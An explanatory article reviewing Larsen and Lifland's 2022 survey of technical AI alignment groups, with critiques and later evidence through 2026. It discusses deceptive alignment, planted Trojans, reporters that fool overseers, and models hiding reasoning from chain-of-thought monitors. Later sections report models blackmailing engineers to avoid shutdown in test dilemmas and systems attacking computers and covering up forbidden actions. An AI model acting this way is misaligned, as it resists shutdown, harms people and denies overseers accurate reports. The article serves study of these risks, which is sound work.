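# Larsen and Lifland's 2022 survey of technical AI alignment research

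## What was the 2022 survey, and what field did it describe?

Technical AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. People in the field distinguish it from AI policy and governance, which concern the rules for how companies and governments build and use AI. In *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland (2022) tried to describe everyone then doing this research. They summarised 24 organisations, academic labs and individual projects, and gave their opinion of nearly all of them. They published the post on 29 August 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion site where the dangers of AI have long been a topic, and on the Alignment Forum, its sister site for researchers, and last edited it on 9 October.

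Larsen and Lifland surveyed work intended to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. This is a narrower field than "AI safety" in the everyday sense. Most of the researchers had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, which nobody had built in August 2022. The best-known language model then was OpenAI's GPT-3. GPT-4 was still a rumour, and ChatGPT was released three months later.

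### The authors and their post

Larsen and Lifland described their backgrounds in the comments after a reader, Charlie Steiner, asked who they were. Larsen was a new graduate spending the summer in SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established alignment researchers, under the independent researcher John Wentworth. Lifland was a forecaster who had worked at Ought, a non-profit that was building an AI research assistant called Elicit. Neither ran a research group. The survey has entries on both Wentworth and Ought, so Larsen and Lifland were judging people they knew well. Larsen disclosed the mentorship in the introduction, and Lifland disclosed the old job beside the opinion on Ought.

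The post grew out of private notes on who was doing what. Larsen wrote about 85% of it, and Lifland wrote the rest and helped to edit and structure it, so "I" in the text means Larsen unless it says otherwise. They estimated that the work took about 75 hours, or little more than three hours per entry, though some of the groups had published for over a decade. They expected mistakes and relied on readers to correct them, citing Cunningham's Law, the internet maxim that the quickest way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. They added the staff figures in the summary table and several of the academic labs because commenters complained that these were missing.

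Larsen and Lifland begin the survey with several warnings. None of the researchers had endorsed the summaries of their work. The length of an entry reflected how much Larsen and Lifland knew about the work, not how good they thought it was. They were not very familiar with alignment research in universities and had included only a few academics. The opinions were "independent impressions", meaning what each author thought before giving weight to other people's beliefs. They added that many of these impressions had "low resilience".

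A table after the warnings lists the problem, current approach and scale for each of the 24 entries. The entries follow in roughly alphabetical order. Each has a summary, sometimes a guess at the motivation, and usually an opinion from Larsen, Lifland or both. Organisations with several lines of work get several sub-entries. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has five, the start-up Conjecture has four and Anthropic has three. The survey then lists its omissions, which include the Future of Life Institute, many independent researchers and a number of academics. An appendix contains two attempts to classify the groups and Larsen's overall view.

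The entry on Aligned AI, Stuart Armstrong's start-up, is fairly typical. The table lists its problem as "model splintering" and its scale as two to five researchers since February 2022. The problem, as the entry explains it, is that an AI learns from a limited set of examples that many different rules fit equally well, so an arbitrary choice among the rules will probably miss the one that people wanted. Armstrong planned to generate all the ways of extending the reward data that are consistent with training, then pick a safe one.

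To illustrate the first step, Larsen used Aligned AI's own test problem, an image classifier for lions and huskies. In the training photographs, every lion stands in a desert and every husky in snow, so a classifier can label them all correctly from either the animal or the background alone. Given a husky on sand, a classifier based on the animal would label it a husky, while one based on the background would label it a lion. Ordinary training produces one classifier, with no guarantee of which. A good extrapolation algorithm would produce both, though strictly it need only produce a set that yields the correct classifier as a linear combination. For the second step, the entry mentions conservatism, deference to humans, and an automated filter for goals such as deception.

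Larsen liked that Armstrong was working on distribution shift, the difference between the data a system trains on and the situations it later encounters. But Larsen could not see how the plan would work with deep learning, because a developer with a correct statement of human goals would still need a way to get a neural network to adopt them.

Larsen and Lifland wrote that no good source on "who is doing what and why" existed, though they listed six earlier overviews. Evan Hubinger had compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, and Andrew Critch had assessed research areas by their relevance to existential safety. Both organised their surveys by idea rather than by group. Neel Nanda had written a general overview of the landscape, and Nate Soares, of MIRI, had reviewed various plans to argue that they missed the hard parts of the problem. The writer Larks reviewed the literature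 every year and compared charities for donors, and 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, kept a list of places to work. The 2022 survey was new in combining nearly every group they could find, the reasoning behind each group's work as an outsider understood it, and a frank opinion of that work, on one page that a newcomer could read in an afternoon.

### The problems on the list

The entries included three companies that built large AI models and also employed alignment researchers (OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic), as well as non-profits, start-ups, university labs and one person's summer project. Nine of the 24 had started or announced themselves in 2021 or 2022. The two oldest, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, dated from about 2005. Neither still does technical alignment research, because FHI closed in 2024 and MIRI turned to advocacy the same year.

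Much of their work concerned outer alignment, the problem of specifying a training objective that captures what people want. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, under Stuart Russell, approached it through cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a mathematical model in which a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. Because the machine is uncertain about the reward, it has a reason to defer to the person and accept correction.

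OpenAI took a more practical approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, and the model is trained to produce more of what they rate highly. This depends on people being able to tell good outputs from bad ones. Jan Leike, who then directed the safety team, thought the core difficulty of alignment was what happens when people can no longer tell the difference, a problem listed in the table as "scalable oversight". OpenAI planned to have AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, in a hierarchy with humans at the bottom, and eventually to have AI do alignment research.

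Even with a perfect objective, there is still the problem of inner alignment, which is ensuring that the trained system adopts the intended goal and not another that fits the training data. The survey's clearest example comes from a paper that David Krueger of Cambridge worked on. The researchers trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. The reward was correct, but the cheese was in the top right corner of every training maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent still went to the top right corner.

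Many of these researchers worried most about deceptive alignment, in which a system whose goals differ from its developers' behaves well in training so that they will not change it. At MIRI, Hubinger looked for a property that would rule out deception and that developers could check at every point in training. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran a competition on detecting Trojans, which served as a stand-in for deceptive alignment. A Trojan is a hidden flaw that someone plants in a network through its training data. A few hundred poisoned examples among three million can make a network misbehave on one rare class of inputs and work normally on everything else.

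Good behaviour in tests cannot settle whether a system is deceptive, which is one reason so many groups worked on interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes internally. At Anthropic, Chris Olah's team looked for circuits, small parts of a network whose function a person can work out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) took a theoretical approach. It considered a model that predicts the state of the world and acts on its predictions, and wanted to train a second model, a "reporter", to report those predictions to people. But a reporter that merely outputs what a human would believe also fits human-labelled training data, and may be easier to learn.

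### How many people there were

Larsen and Lifland gave no total. Adding up the figures in their table gives 227 to 248 people.

| Entry | People | Whom the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 35 | technical staff, with a question mark |
| OpenAI | 30 | alignment researchers (another 100 worked on capabilities) |
| DeepMind | 20–25 | two alignment teams, in full-time equivalents (FTE) |
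| CHAI | about 20 | FTE, with a question mark |
| Conjecture | about 20 | FTE |
| Redwood Research | 12–15 | research staff |
| MIRI | 11 | research staff |
| Ought | 10 | employees |
| Truthful AI | about 10 | people on one research project |
| Jacob Steinhardt's lab | 9 | PhD students and postdocs |
| Fund for Alignment Research (FAR) | 9 | four leaders and a guess of five engineers |
| CAIS | 7–10 | FTE |
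| David Krueger's lab | 7 | students |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 5–10 | FTE |
| Team Shard | 4–6 | people |
| Seven smallest entries together | 18–21 | researchers, people or FTE |
| Labs of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Sam Bowman | no figure | – |
| **Total** | **227–248** | |

The five largest entries together had 125 to 130 people, a little over half of the researchers in the survey. Seven entries, nearly a third of the total, had five people or fewer: Aligned AI, ARC, Steven Byrnes's project on brain-like AGI, the game developer Encultured, Tamera Lanham's summer project on overseeing a model's written reasoning, the causal incentives group at FHI, and Wentworth's work on selection theorems. These seven had about 20 people between them, less than a tenth of the researchers.

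The total is imprecise because the figures cover different kinds of staff. Anthropic's figure includes all technical staff, even people who trained models, while OpenAI's excludes them. A first-year doctoral student in Steinhardt's lab counts the same as a senior researcher at DeepMind. FHI adds three people to the total for its causal group, although the whole institute had about 20 staff, most of whom did other work. Some people may be counted twice, since the causal group was a joint venture with DeepMind.

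An independent headcount from 2022, also built up organisation by organisation, came to 277 technical researchers, with a range from 99 to 558. This is close to Larsen and Lifland's total, but probably only because they counted too many people at the large organisations and missed most of the independent researchers, two errors that roughly cancel. The other headcount has 15 people at Anthropic and 10 at Conjecture, about half of Larsen and Lifland's figures. It also includes some 80 people outside the listed organisations, mostly independent researchers, students and trainees, without whom its total would be 197. Either way, the technical field was in the low hundreds.

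The field has grown a good deal since then. An update of the same headcount in September 2025 found about 620 people at 68 technical organisations, and nearly 500 more in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. Several of the largest technical groups on the newer list did not exist when Larsen and Lifland wrote, including the UK's AI Security Institute, with about 50 technical staff, and the evaluation organisation METR, with about 31. METR grew out of a Beth Barnes project that the 2022 survey covers in a sub-entry under ARC. Even 620 is probably low, because the headcount misses people who do safety research at organisations that do not call themselves safety organisations. Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote in a February 2026 article for 80,000 Hours, *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, that "only a few thousand" people were focused on the most important challenges from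 AI. That figure includes policy as well as technical work, so it does not contradict the lower one.

The number of published safety papers has grown much faster than the headcounts. In *Whose Safety?*, a study of how little safety research deals with racial harm, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract. They counted only research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as safety research. The conferences accepted 34 such papers in 2020, 160 in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025, and their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. The most likely explanation for the faster growth is that much of the new work comes from academics and company researchers outside the organisations included in the headcounts. In 2022 a diligent outsider could still hope to cover most of the field by going from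 group to group.

### How the authors sorted the work

In the appendix, Larsen and Lifland placed 12 of the groups on a scale from conceptual work (thinking about how to align powerful AI) to applied work (learning about the problem through experiments on AI systems). MIRI, Wentworth and ARC were mostly conceptual. Team Shard, CHAI and DeepMind were mixed. Conjecture, Encultured, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood and Ought were mostly applied.

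The three columns are very unequal in staff. The conceptual groups had about 16 people in total, the mixed ones 44 to 51, and the applied ones 110 to 113. The survey could easily give readers a different impression, because MIRI's five sub-entries and Wentworth's long one take up far more space than their staff numbers would suggest. Conference papers are even more weighted towards experiment. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro found for 2020 to 2025, 72% were on interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 37 were on agent foundations, the mathematical study of goals and agency that MIRI and Wentworth pursued. Conceptual researchers published largely on forums, though, so conference proceedings undercount them.

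The other classification is a chart with two axes: how hard a group's leaders thought alignment was, and how promising they thought it was to automate alignment research rather than solve the problem directly. Larsen and Lifland treated the first as close to the leaders' probability of catastrophe. They placed each group by their impression of the median view among its leaders, and preferred guessing to leaving a group out. Groups that agreed on the difficulty could still differ on automation. MIRI thought the problem extremely hard and worked on it directly, through mathematics. Conjecture also thought it hard, and expected AGI within about five to ten years, but put part of its effort into language models that could speed up alignment research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Ought also hoped that AI could help with the research. According to the summary table, Conjecture and these three organisations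 employed about 95 people, around two fifths of the total, though many of them worked on other things.

The appendix closes with Larsen's overall view of what this research was supposed to achieve. It centers on the "alignment tax", the extra research, computing power and engineering time needed to make an AI aligned as well as capable. For AGI to go well, Larsen thought, the tax has to be low enough for some developer to put in the extra resources, and the developer who builds the first AGI has to actually put them in, both before anyone builds a system that causes a catastrophe. Technical alignment research mostly serves to lower the tax. Larsen also expected the field to keep growing exponentially until AGI arrived, so most of the work would get done shortly before then. Larsen therefore considered a delay in AGI more valuable than almost any single result, and was usually unenthusiastic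 about safety research that also made AI systems more capable.

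## How did the authors judge the agendas, and have their judgements held up?

Larsen and Lifland gave similar opinions of most agendas, though they disagreed about how dangerous AGI was and how soon it would arrive. They mentioned these beliefs one at a time in the entries, usually to explain why they liked or disliked something.

### The beliefs behind the opinions

| Belief in 2022 | Larsen | Lifland |
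|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AGI | about 70% | about 45% |
| Chance that deep learning scales to AGI | about 95% | over 80% |
| Median time until AGI | about 10 years | about 25–30 years |
| Chance of AI causing suffering on a vast scale | under 1% | about 5% |

The last row explains why both were sceptical of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works mainly on preventing such suffering. The other three rows matter more because they lead to three questions that recur throughout the opinions.

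Larsen and Lifland both expected AGI to come from deep learning, the training of large neural networks, so they asked whether the work dealt with inner alignment and deception in such networks. Larsen's objection to Aligned AI, that stating human goals correctly is not enough, recurs in the opinions on CHAI and Dylan Hadfield-Menell.

They also asked whether the research could help before AGI arrived. Larsen's median estimate put AGI ten years away, so a theory that needed ten years to mature would have an even chance of arriving too late. Lifland gave AGI only a 10 to 15% chance of arriving within ten years and was more patient with slow research.

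Finally, they asked whether the work made AI more capable. Larsen thought it about 80% likely that the first safe AGI would need more than a year of extra development, which could let a less careful rival overtake. He thought the main effect of OpenAI's work was to advance capabilities. Anthropic had published results on how performance grows with model size, data and computing power, and Larsen wished it had shared them only with safety researchers.

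### Three agendas

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is ARC's name for the problem of training a reporter that tells people what another model, the predictor, believes. ELK did well by these standards. With a reliable reporter, developers could check the predictor throughout training. Each training step changes a network only slightly, so the reporter would reveal any misalignment while it was still slight, and developers could correct it or stop training. Larsen called ELK one of the most promising approaches because it dealt with deception directly.

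Larsen still had several doubts. Nobody knew whether ELK could be solved even in theory. If developers train the predictor until the reporter's output shows no problems, they may get one that fools the reporter. A reporter capable enough to understand the predictor might also collude with it, or become dangerous itself.

Larsen thought much less of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, CHAI's model of a machine that is uncertain about a person's reward and so defers to the person. The model assumes that the machine is trying to maximise the person's reward. With deep learning, the hard part is getting it to try, so Larsen thought the approach replaced the problem with a harder one. Lifland's understanding was that Stuart Russell and others mainly expected it to help if deep learning did not scale to AGI. If so, it has a 5% chance of being relevant by Larsen's estimate and less than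 20% by Lifland's. Larsen promised a complete change of mind if someone found a way to make the approach work with deep learning.

Infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy's research programme at MIRI, had the opposite problem. Larsen admired it but doubted that it would be ready. Kosoy wanted to first work out what alignment would look like with unlimited computing power, then make the solution practical. There is a precedent in computer chess, where the minimax algorithm shows how a machine could play perfectly in principle. It helped people design chess programs even though no machine can run it in full. An AI cannot hold a complete model of a world that contains the AI itself, so Kosoy developed a theory of imprecise probability that lets it reason with a partial one.

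One proposal built on infra-Bayesianism would have an AI identify the agents that existed before it, discard the powerful or non-human ones, infer what the rest wanted, and pursue a combination of those goals. Larsen thought infra-Bayesianism was by far the most promising direction if alignment turned out to require a formal understanding of AI, but gave this type of theory less than a 10% chance of connecting with deep learning in time. Larsen was much more optimistic about it on longer timelines.

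### Interpretability and model size

Larsen doubted that the work of Chris Olah's team at Anthropic would scale to AGI. Larsen believed that networks were hard to interpret mainly because of their size, and so would become less interpretable as they grew. Larsen added that an example of networks becoming more interpretable with size would be a reason to reconsider, and that such an example might already exist.

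Many researchers blamed the difficulty on superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. Much of that evidence came from the image model InceptionV1, where almost no neurons in the last layer had been easy to interpret. After Cammarata made some ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, 99 to 100% of them were. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has separate neurons for particular cars. Cammarata also estimated that about 90% of neurons in a language model with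 32 billion parameters have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, and reported similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

If Cammarata is right, size is not the main obstacle. Still, this is not quite the example Larsen asked for, because the networks stayed legible as they grew but did not clearly become more legible. The figures for language models are also preliminary, and they depend on what counts as a single job.

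In Anthropic's November 2026 study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap examined what each neuron adds to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports studying individual neurons in both small and large models, so it is not evidence about model size. Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, appeared the same month and covers a single model.

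Researchers who did compare model sizes got mixed results. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond to the same inputs in independently trained models, using language models of up to 30 billion parameters. These shared neurons became more selective in larger models, which is close to what Larsen wanted to see, but the other neurons remained less selective. The number of shared neurons also grew more slowly than the total number of neurons, in proportion to the total raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. At that rate, a network with 50 times as many neurons has 7 to 15 times as many shared ones, so their share of the total falls by a factor of three to seven.

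In reply to Goodfire, the LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token (a word or part of a word) to keep its predictions almost unchanged. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons, or about 14,000, while the largest needed 21.5%, or about 286,000. So even if each neuron is easy to understand, a full explanation of one prediction gets longer as models grow.

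The clearest example of improvement comes from networks designed to be interpretable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which all four measures of interpretability improved as computing power increased a thousandfold. These results would probably have interested Larsen, but the leading companies' models are not designed this way.

The original programme of fully reverse-engineering a network has not reached the largest models. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) concluded that detailed methods such as circuit discovery can need impractical amounts of computing power on frontier models, while methods that need less often give only a coarse picture. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).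 Anthropic's team has made a similar move, and its priorities are now monitoring models and finding the causes of misbehaviour, as Lindsey (2026) explained in December in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

The evidence therefore contradicts Larsen's reason more than it contradicts the prediction. Size looks less important than Larsen thought, but it is still unclear whether anyone can interpret an AGI well enough to make it safe.

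### Training models to be helpful, honest and harmless

Anthropic had fine-tuned a language model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Larsen expected this to make current models less obviously misaligned but not to help align AGI at all, because it did not address what Larsen saw as the core problems. The company kept the approach, and its *Alignment* page still uses those three words to describe the goal of its training.

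The best evidence against Larsen's judgement is that some of this training now carries over to situations very different from the training examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used a test that placed models in fictional dilemmas, where earlier models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, combined with stories of AIs behaving well, cut misbehaviour by more than two-thirds, although the material was unrelated to the test scenario. By contrast, training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

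None of this settles what the models have learned. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude is now alignment pretrained* objected that Claude might have learned ethical values, or only a proxy that correlates with them in training. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on documents discussing different statements of how a model should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values, which shows why a proxy is hard to rule out. Developers can use this effect to steer a model, but it also means that the same examples of good behaviour are compatible with more than one set of values, which is the problem that worried Larsen.

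Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also described recent cases in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. "Not at all" now looks too strong, since the training does more than improve behaviour on familiar cases. It is still unclear whether the larger judgement, that the training leaves inner alignment unsolved, is right.

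### Evaluations of power-seeking

Beth Barnes at ARC was building a dataset of simulated situations in which a language model tries to gain power. It was meant to provide an automated test of how close a model was to being dangerous, so that companies would know whether they could safely build a larger one. The test measured whether a model could seek power successfully, not whether it was inclined to. Lifland was very excited about the project, mainly as a way to find out how much models understood about their own situation.

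Larsen thought it would help only if AI improved gradually enough for people to keep measuring it, and was about 70% confident that capabilities would jump too fast. Even with gradual progress, someone would have to get companies to slow down when the results were bad.

Barnes's project became ARC Evals, which separated from ARC in 2023 and took the name METR. It is now best known for its time horizons, which measure the length of software tasks an AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, called the trend in time horizons the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding, despite its flaws. Lifland estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every four and a half months, which is fast, but an outside organisation can track it from one model to the next.

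So far this counts against Larsen's 70%. The condition still seems right, but METR's latest findings are less reassuring about whether it will continue to hold. In autumn 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November at under 4%. METR measured this jump, but a larger one could happen between evaluations.

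### Reading a model's written reasoning

Tamera Lanham's summer project started from the fact that language models often do better when they write out their reasoning. If an AGI wrote its reasoning in English, an overseer could read it and look for deception. This could fail if the model hid its real reasoning in innocent-looking text, or if the overseer missed visible deception.

English is also not the most efficient language to reason in, so reinforcement learning, which rewards results, pushes a model towards other forms of reasoning. Training on human text keeps it closer to English. The project's central question was how to stop the reasoning from moving inside the network, where people cannot read it.

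Larsen thought this worth exploring, though catching deception is easier than removing it. John Wentworth had pointed out that the approach would also miss an AI that wiped out humanity as a side effect of some other plan, since it might have no deceptive thoughts for an overseer to find. Lifland thought the idea much more promising if AGI came soon, from something like the language models of 2022.

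This judgement has held up best of the five. In 2023, Lanham led work at Anthropic on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers. Companies later began training models to reason at length before answering, and reading that reasoning became a common way to look for misbehaviour. This practice is now known as chain-of-thought monitoring.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning may not stay useful for long. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, according to Lindsey. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey gave this as one reason for Anthropic's interpretability team to work on monitoring a model's internal activations.

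### Text predictors and trained agents

Conjecture and OpenAI both hoped to use AI for alignment research, but Larsen and Lifland preferred Conjecture's plan. Conjecture wanted to use a language model trained only to predict text. Given the right opening to a document, such a model might continue it with good alignment research. Larsen thought this would avoid many of the problems with agents, which search for the most effective way to achieve a goal.

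It had its own dangers. A model might simulate a scheming character that started acting on its own, or the model might seize computers to make its predictions more accurate. Conjecture was studying a harmless version of the first problem by having a language model play chess, then looking inside it for a part that was trying to win.

In a footnote, Larsen explained the different reactions to the two companies. OpenAI's plan used reinforcement learning, which could produce agents that seek power, exploit flaws in their objectives or acquire the wrong goals. Larsen thought that a hypothetical GPT-6 trained with reinforcement learning would be much more likely to pose an existential risk than one trained only to predict text.

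OpenAI now has models called GPT-6, but the industry took the route that Larsen feared. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) listed four drivers of progress that were all still working: pretraining (mostly text prediction), reinforcement learning, more computation when models are used, and software that lets models act as agents.

Some of the resulting systems have misbehaved seriously, including those that carried out the attacks and attempted the cover-ups that Lindsey described. In October 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use.

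These cases give some support to Larsen's concern about trained agents. The comparison with Conjecture's plan remains open because there is no pure text predictor of similar ability. It is also unclear whether a pure text predictor would have been capable enough to do the research.

### The authors' later work and forecasts

Larsen left technical research soon after the survey. According to the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Show podcast, Larsen worked briefly at MIRI and then co-founded the Center for AI Policy, a non-profit that sought US policies to guard against national security risks from AI. Lifland continued to work on forecasting.

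Larsen and Lifland worked together again on *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent over the course of 2027, with one ending where developers slow down and another where they race. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

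AI progress was at first slower than the scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. In August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts only slightly earlier.

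They then changed their minds because of METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, all the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They roughly mean AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

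In 2022 Lifland's median forecast for AGI was around 2050, and Larsen's was around 2032. Lifland's forecast has since moved earlier by far more than differences in how the milestones are defined could explain. This undercuts some of Lifland's more generous opinions in the survey. For example, Lifland liked Conjecture's slow work on research methods more than Larsen did, probably because of those longer timelines. Lifland and the other forecasters now want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which is close to Larsen's view in 2022 that extra time was worth more than almost any research result.

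## What did researchers correct, and what did the authors change?

The post drew 90 comments, and many of the most useful came from people whose work it described. On 1 September 2022, three days after publication, Larsen announced "a fairly large edit" in response. Commenters had often quoted the sentence they objected to, so readers can still compare some of the original wording with the last version.

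By then Larsen and Lifland had added four university labs, the causal incentives group at FHI, the Fund for Alignment Research (FAR) and the column of staff figures. They had also revised the entries on DeepMind, CAIS, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and shard theory. A footnote dates the last update to 9 October but doesn't list the changes. A LessWrong moderator wanted to feature the post but waited for the edits to slow.

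### Descriptions of organisations

The biggest gap in the first version was DeepMind, and Larsen admitted to not knowing what its technical alignment work looked like. Rohin Shah, who had joined DeepMind in late 2020, replied that its two alignment teams had done at least some work on many of the problems listed under other groups. For example, Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar had entered ARC's prize competition on eliciting latent knowledge. Shah warned that this was the work of particular people and might not represent the team's views. Krakovna added work on threat models, which are accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe. One of them was the "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new situations but its alignment does not.

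Larsen had not known about most of these projects. The revised entry links to Shah's comment and describes DeepMind as pursuing many lines of research with no single agenda. This description is more accurate, but it fits badly into a table with one problem and one approach per row, which suits a small group with a single plan, such as Aligned AI.

The same difficulty arose with CHAI. A former intern described it as a collection of researchers doing different things, and said Stuart Russell's agenda only sometimes overlapped with his students' agendas. The last version describes CHAI as diverse, but both of its opinions on CHAI are about Russell's cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

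Krakovna also supplied the figure of 20 to 25 full-time staff, which went into the table, and described DeepMind's view of alignment's difficulty as "fairly hard". Shah has since sounded fairly optimistic, saying in the interview *Rohin Shah on AGI safety* that the techniques AI companies use were expected to prevent at least catastrophic misalignment. Shah knew of no compelling argument that such misalignment happens by default, but thought the suggestive arguments justified a good deal of work to avert it. This is one researcher's view and does not show that the team as a whole changed its mind.

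The team has since become more structured. In a later recap of its work, Google DeepMind described an alignment group, with subteams for interpretability and scalable oversight, and a second group that tests models for dangerous capabilities.

Thomas Woodside, who had worked at CAIS since it began, thought the survey described CAIS fairly well and suggested a few changes. Larsen had worried that academics trying to win CAIS's competitions would find tricks that work on current models but not on AGI. Woodside mostly agreed, but thought the people who design and fund the competitions were responsible for preventing this. He thought the contestants need not all care about existential risk if the problem is enjoyable and relevant and the rewards are right.

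In the last version, the worry is about "contestants" instead of "academics", and Larsen calls engaging the wider machine learning community "robustly good". The revised entry has an unfinished sentence about what CAIS wants from that community. Another reader had confused CAIS with Comprehensive AI Services, Eric Drexler's proposal for AI as a collection of separate services, and asked for a note to distinguish them. The post spells out the centre's name but has no such note.

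The entry on CLR needed more changes. Jesse Clifton, who worked at both CLR and the Cooperative AI Foundation, asked the authors to separate the two organizations. The foundation shared some staff with CLR but had no formal tie to it, and the foundation's founders worried about many kinds of catastrophe, not only suffering. Clifton also objected to the phrase "foundational game theory research" because the foundation expected to spend most of its money and staff time on machine learning. He added that the phrase did not fit CLR either.

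Larsen and Lifland added a paragraph that distinguishes between the organisations and mentions CLR's work on forecasting, malevolent actors and coordination between AI systems. But the summary table still uses the description that Clifton rejected.

Anthony DiGiovanni, a CLR researcher, corrected a narrower point. The survey had given the impression that CLR's researchers thought more transparency was good for cooperation. DiGiovanni and others were unsure whether a little more transparency would help on balance, though they thought it made some good outcomes possible. Open-source game theory, which studies players that can read each other's code, such as computer programs, provides an example. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, and ordinary players cannot make their cooperation depend on the other's choice. A program that can read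 its opponent's code can choose to cooperate only with programs that will cooperate in return. The survey's last version claims only that transparency "can" increase cooperation, which is consistent with DiGiovanni's view.

Two smaller additions came directly from comments. A reader pointed out that several people were working on projects proposed by Steven Byrnes, and the entry on brain-like AGI now mentions three besides Byrnes. Adam Gleave, a board member of FAR, noted that the survey had left it out and explained its purpose. Gleave saw a few agendas with many staff, mainly RLHF and interpretability, and many other ideas pursued by one to three people each. Gleave thought some of these ideas deserved more people, but the large organisations had their own agendas. FAR was hiring engineers and other technical staff to fill the gap. Its row in the table uses almost the same words as Gleave's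 comment.

### The missing academics

David Krueger, who ran a lab at Cambridge, called the absence of academic groups "a pretty glaring oversight", though not a surprising one on LessWrong. Krueger named four other researchers with some connection to the forum's community (Jacob Steinhardt, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Sam Bowman and Roger Grosse) and three with less (Aleksander Madry, Percy Liang and Scott Niekum). The survey now has entries for Krueger, Steinhardt, Hadfield-Menell and Bowman, but not for the other four.

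Gleave thought the post was a fine survey of people who post on LessWrong or deal closely with its community, but that it needed a major caveat. Team Shard, a small group that had existed for a few months, had a slightly more detailed write-up than DeepMind's alignment staff of more than 20. Infra-Bayesianism, largely one person's work, also had a more detailed write-up than DeepMind's staff. Gleave suggested giving each group's size, age and perhaps funding. The authors added size and age.

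Lifland replied that the omission was not malicious, reported knowing little about what most of these labs did or why, and invited them to send short write-ups. A commenter called aogara thought this request would frustrate professors who had already published their work. The commenter granted that the papers might not explain how the research bears on existential risk, but thought people in AI safety should be able to work that out. Larsen had just spent about two hours trying, and could summarise the research quickly but struggled to find the motivation behind it.

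Krueger thought motivation was the wrong thing to look for, because some research done for other reasons is more relevant to existential risk than research motivated by it. Krueger added that the community would have to judge work by its technical content to fund research on a larger scale.

There are good reasons to agree with this. Larsen and Lifland usually asked about content, such as whether a method deals with deception in neural networks, and they could have asked the same questions of any paper. Woodside, in defending competitions, also assumes that people with other motives can produce useful work. Silva and Oduro's study picked out safety papers by title and abstract, which is close to the method Krueger wanted.

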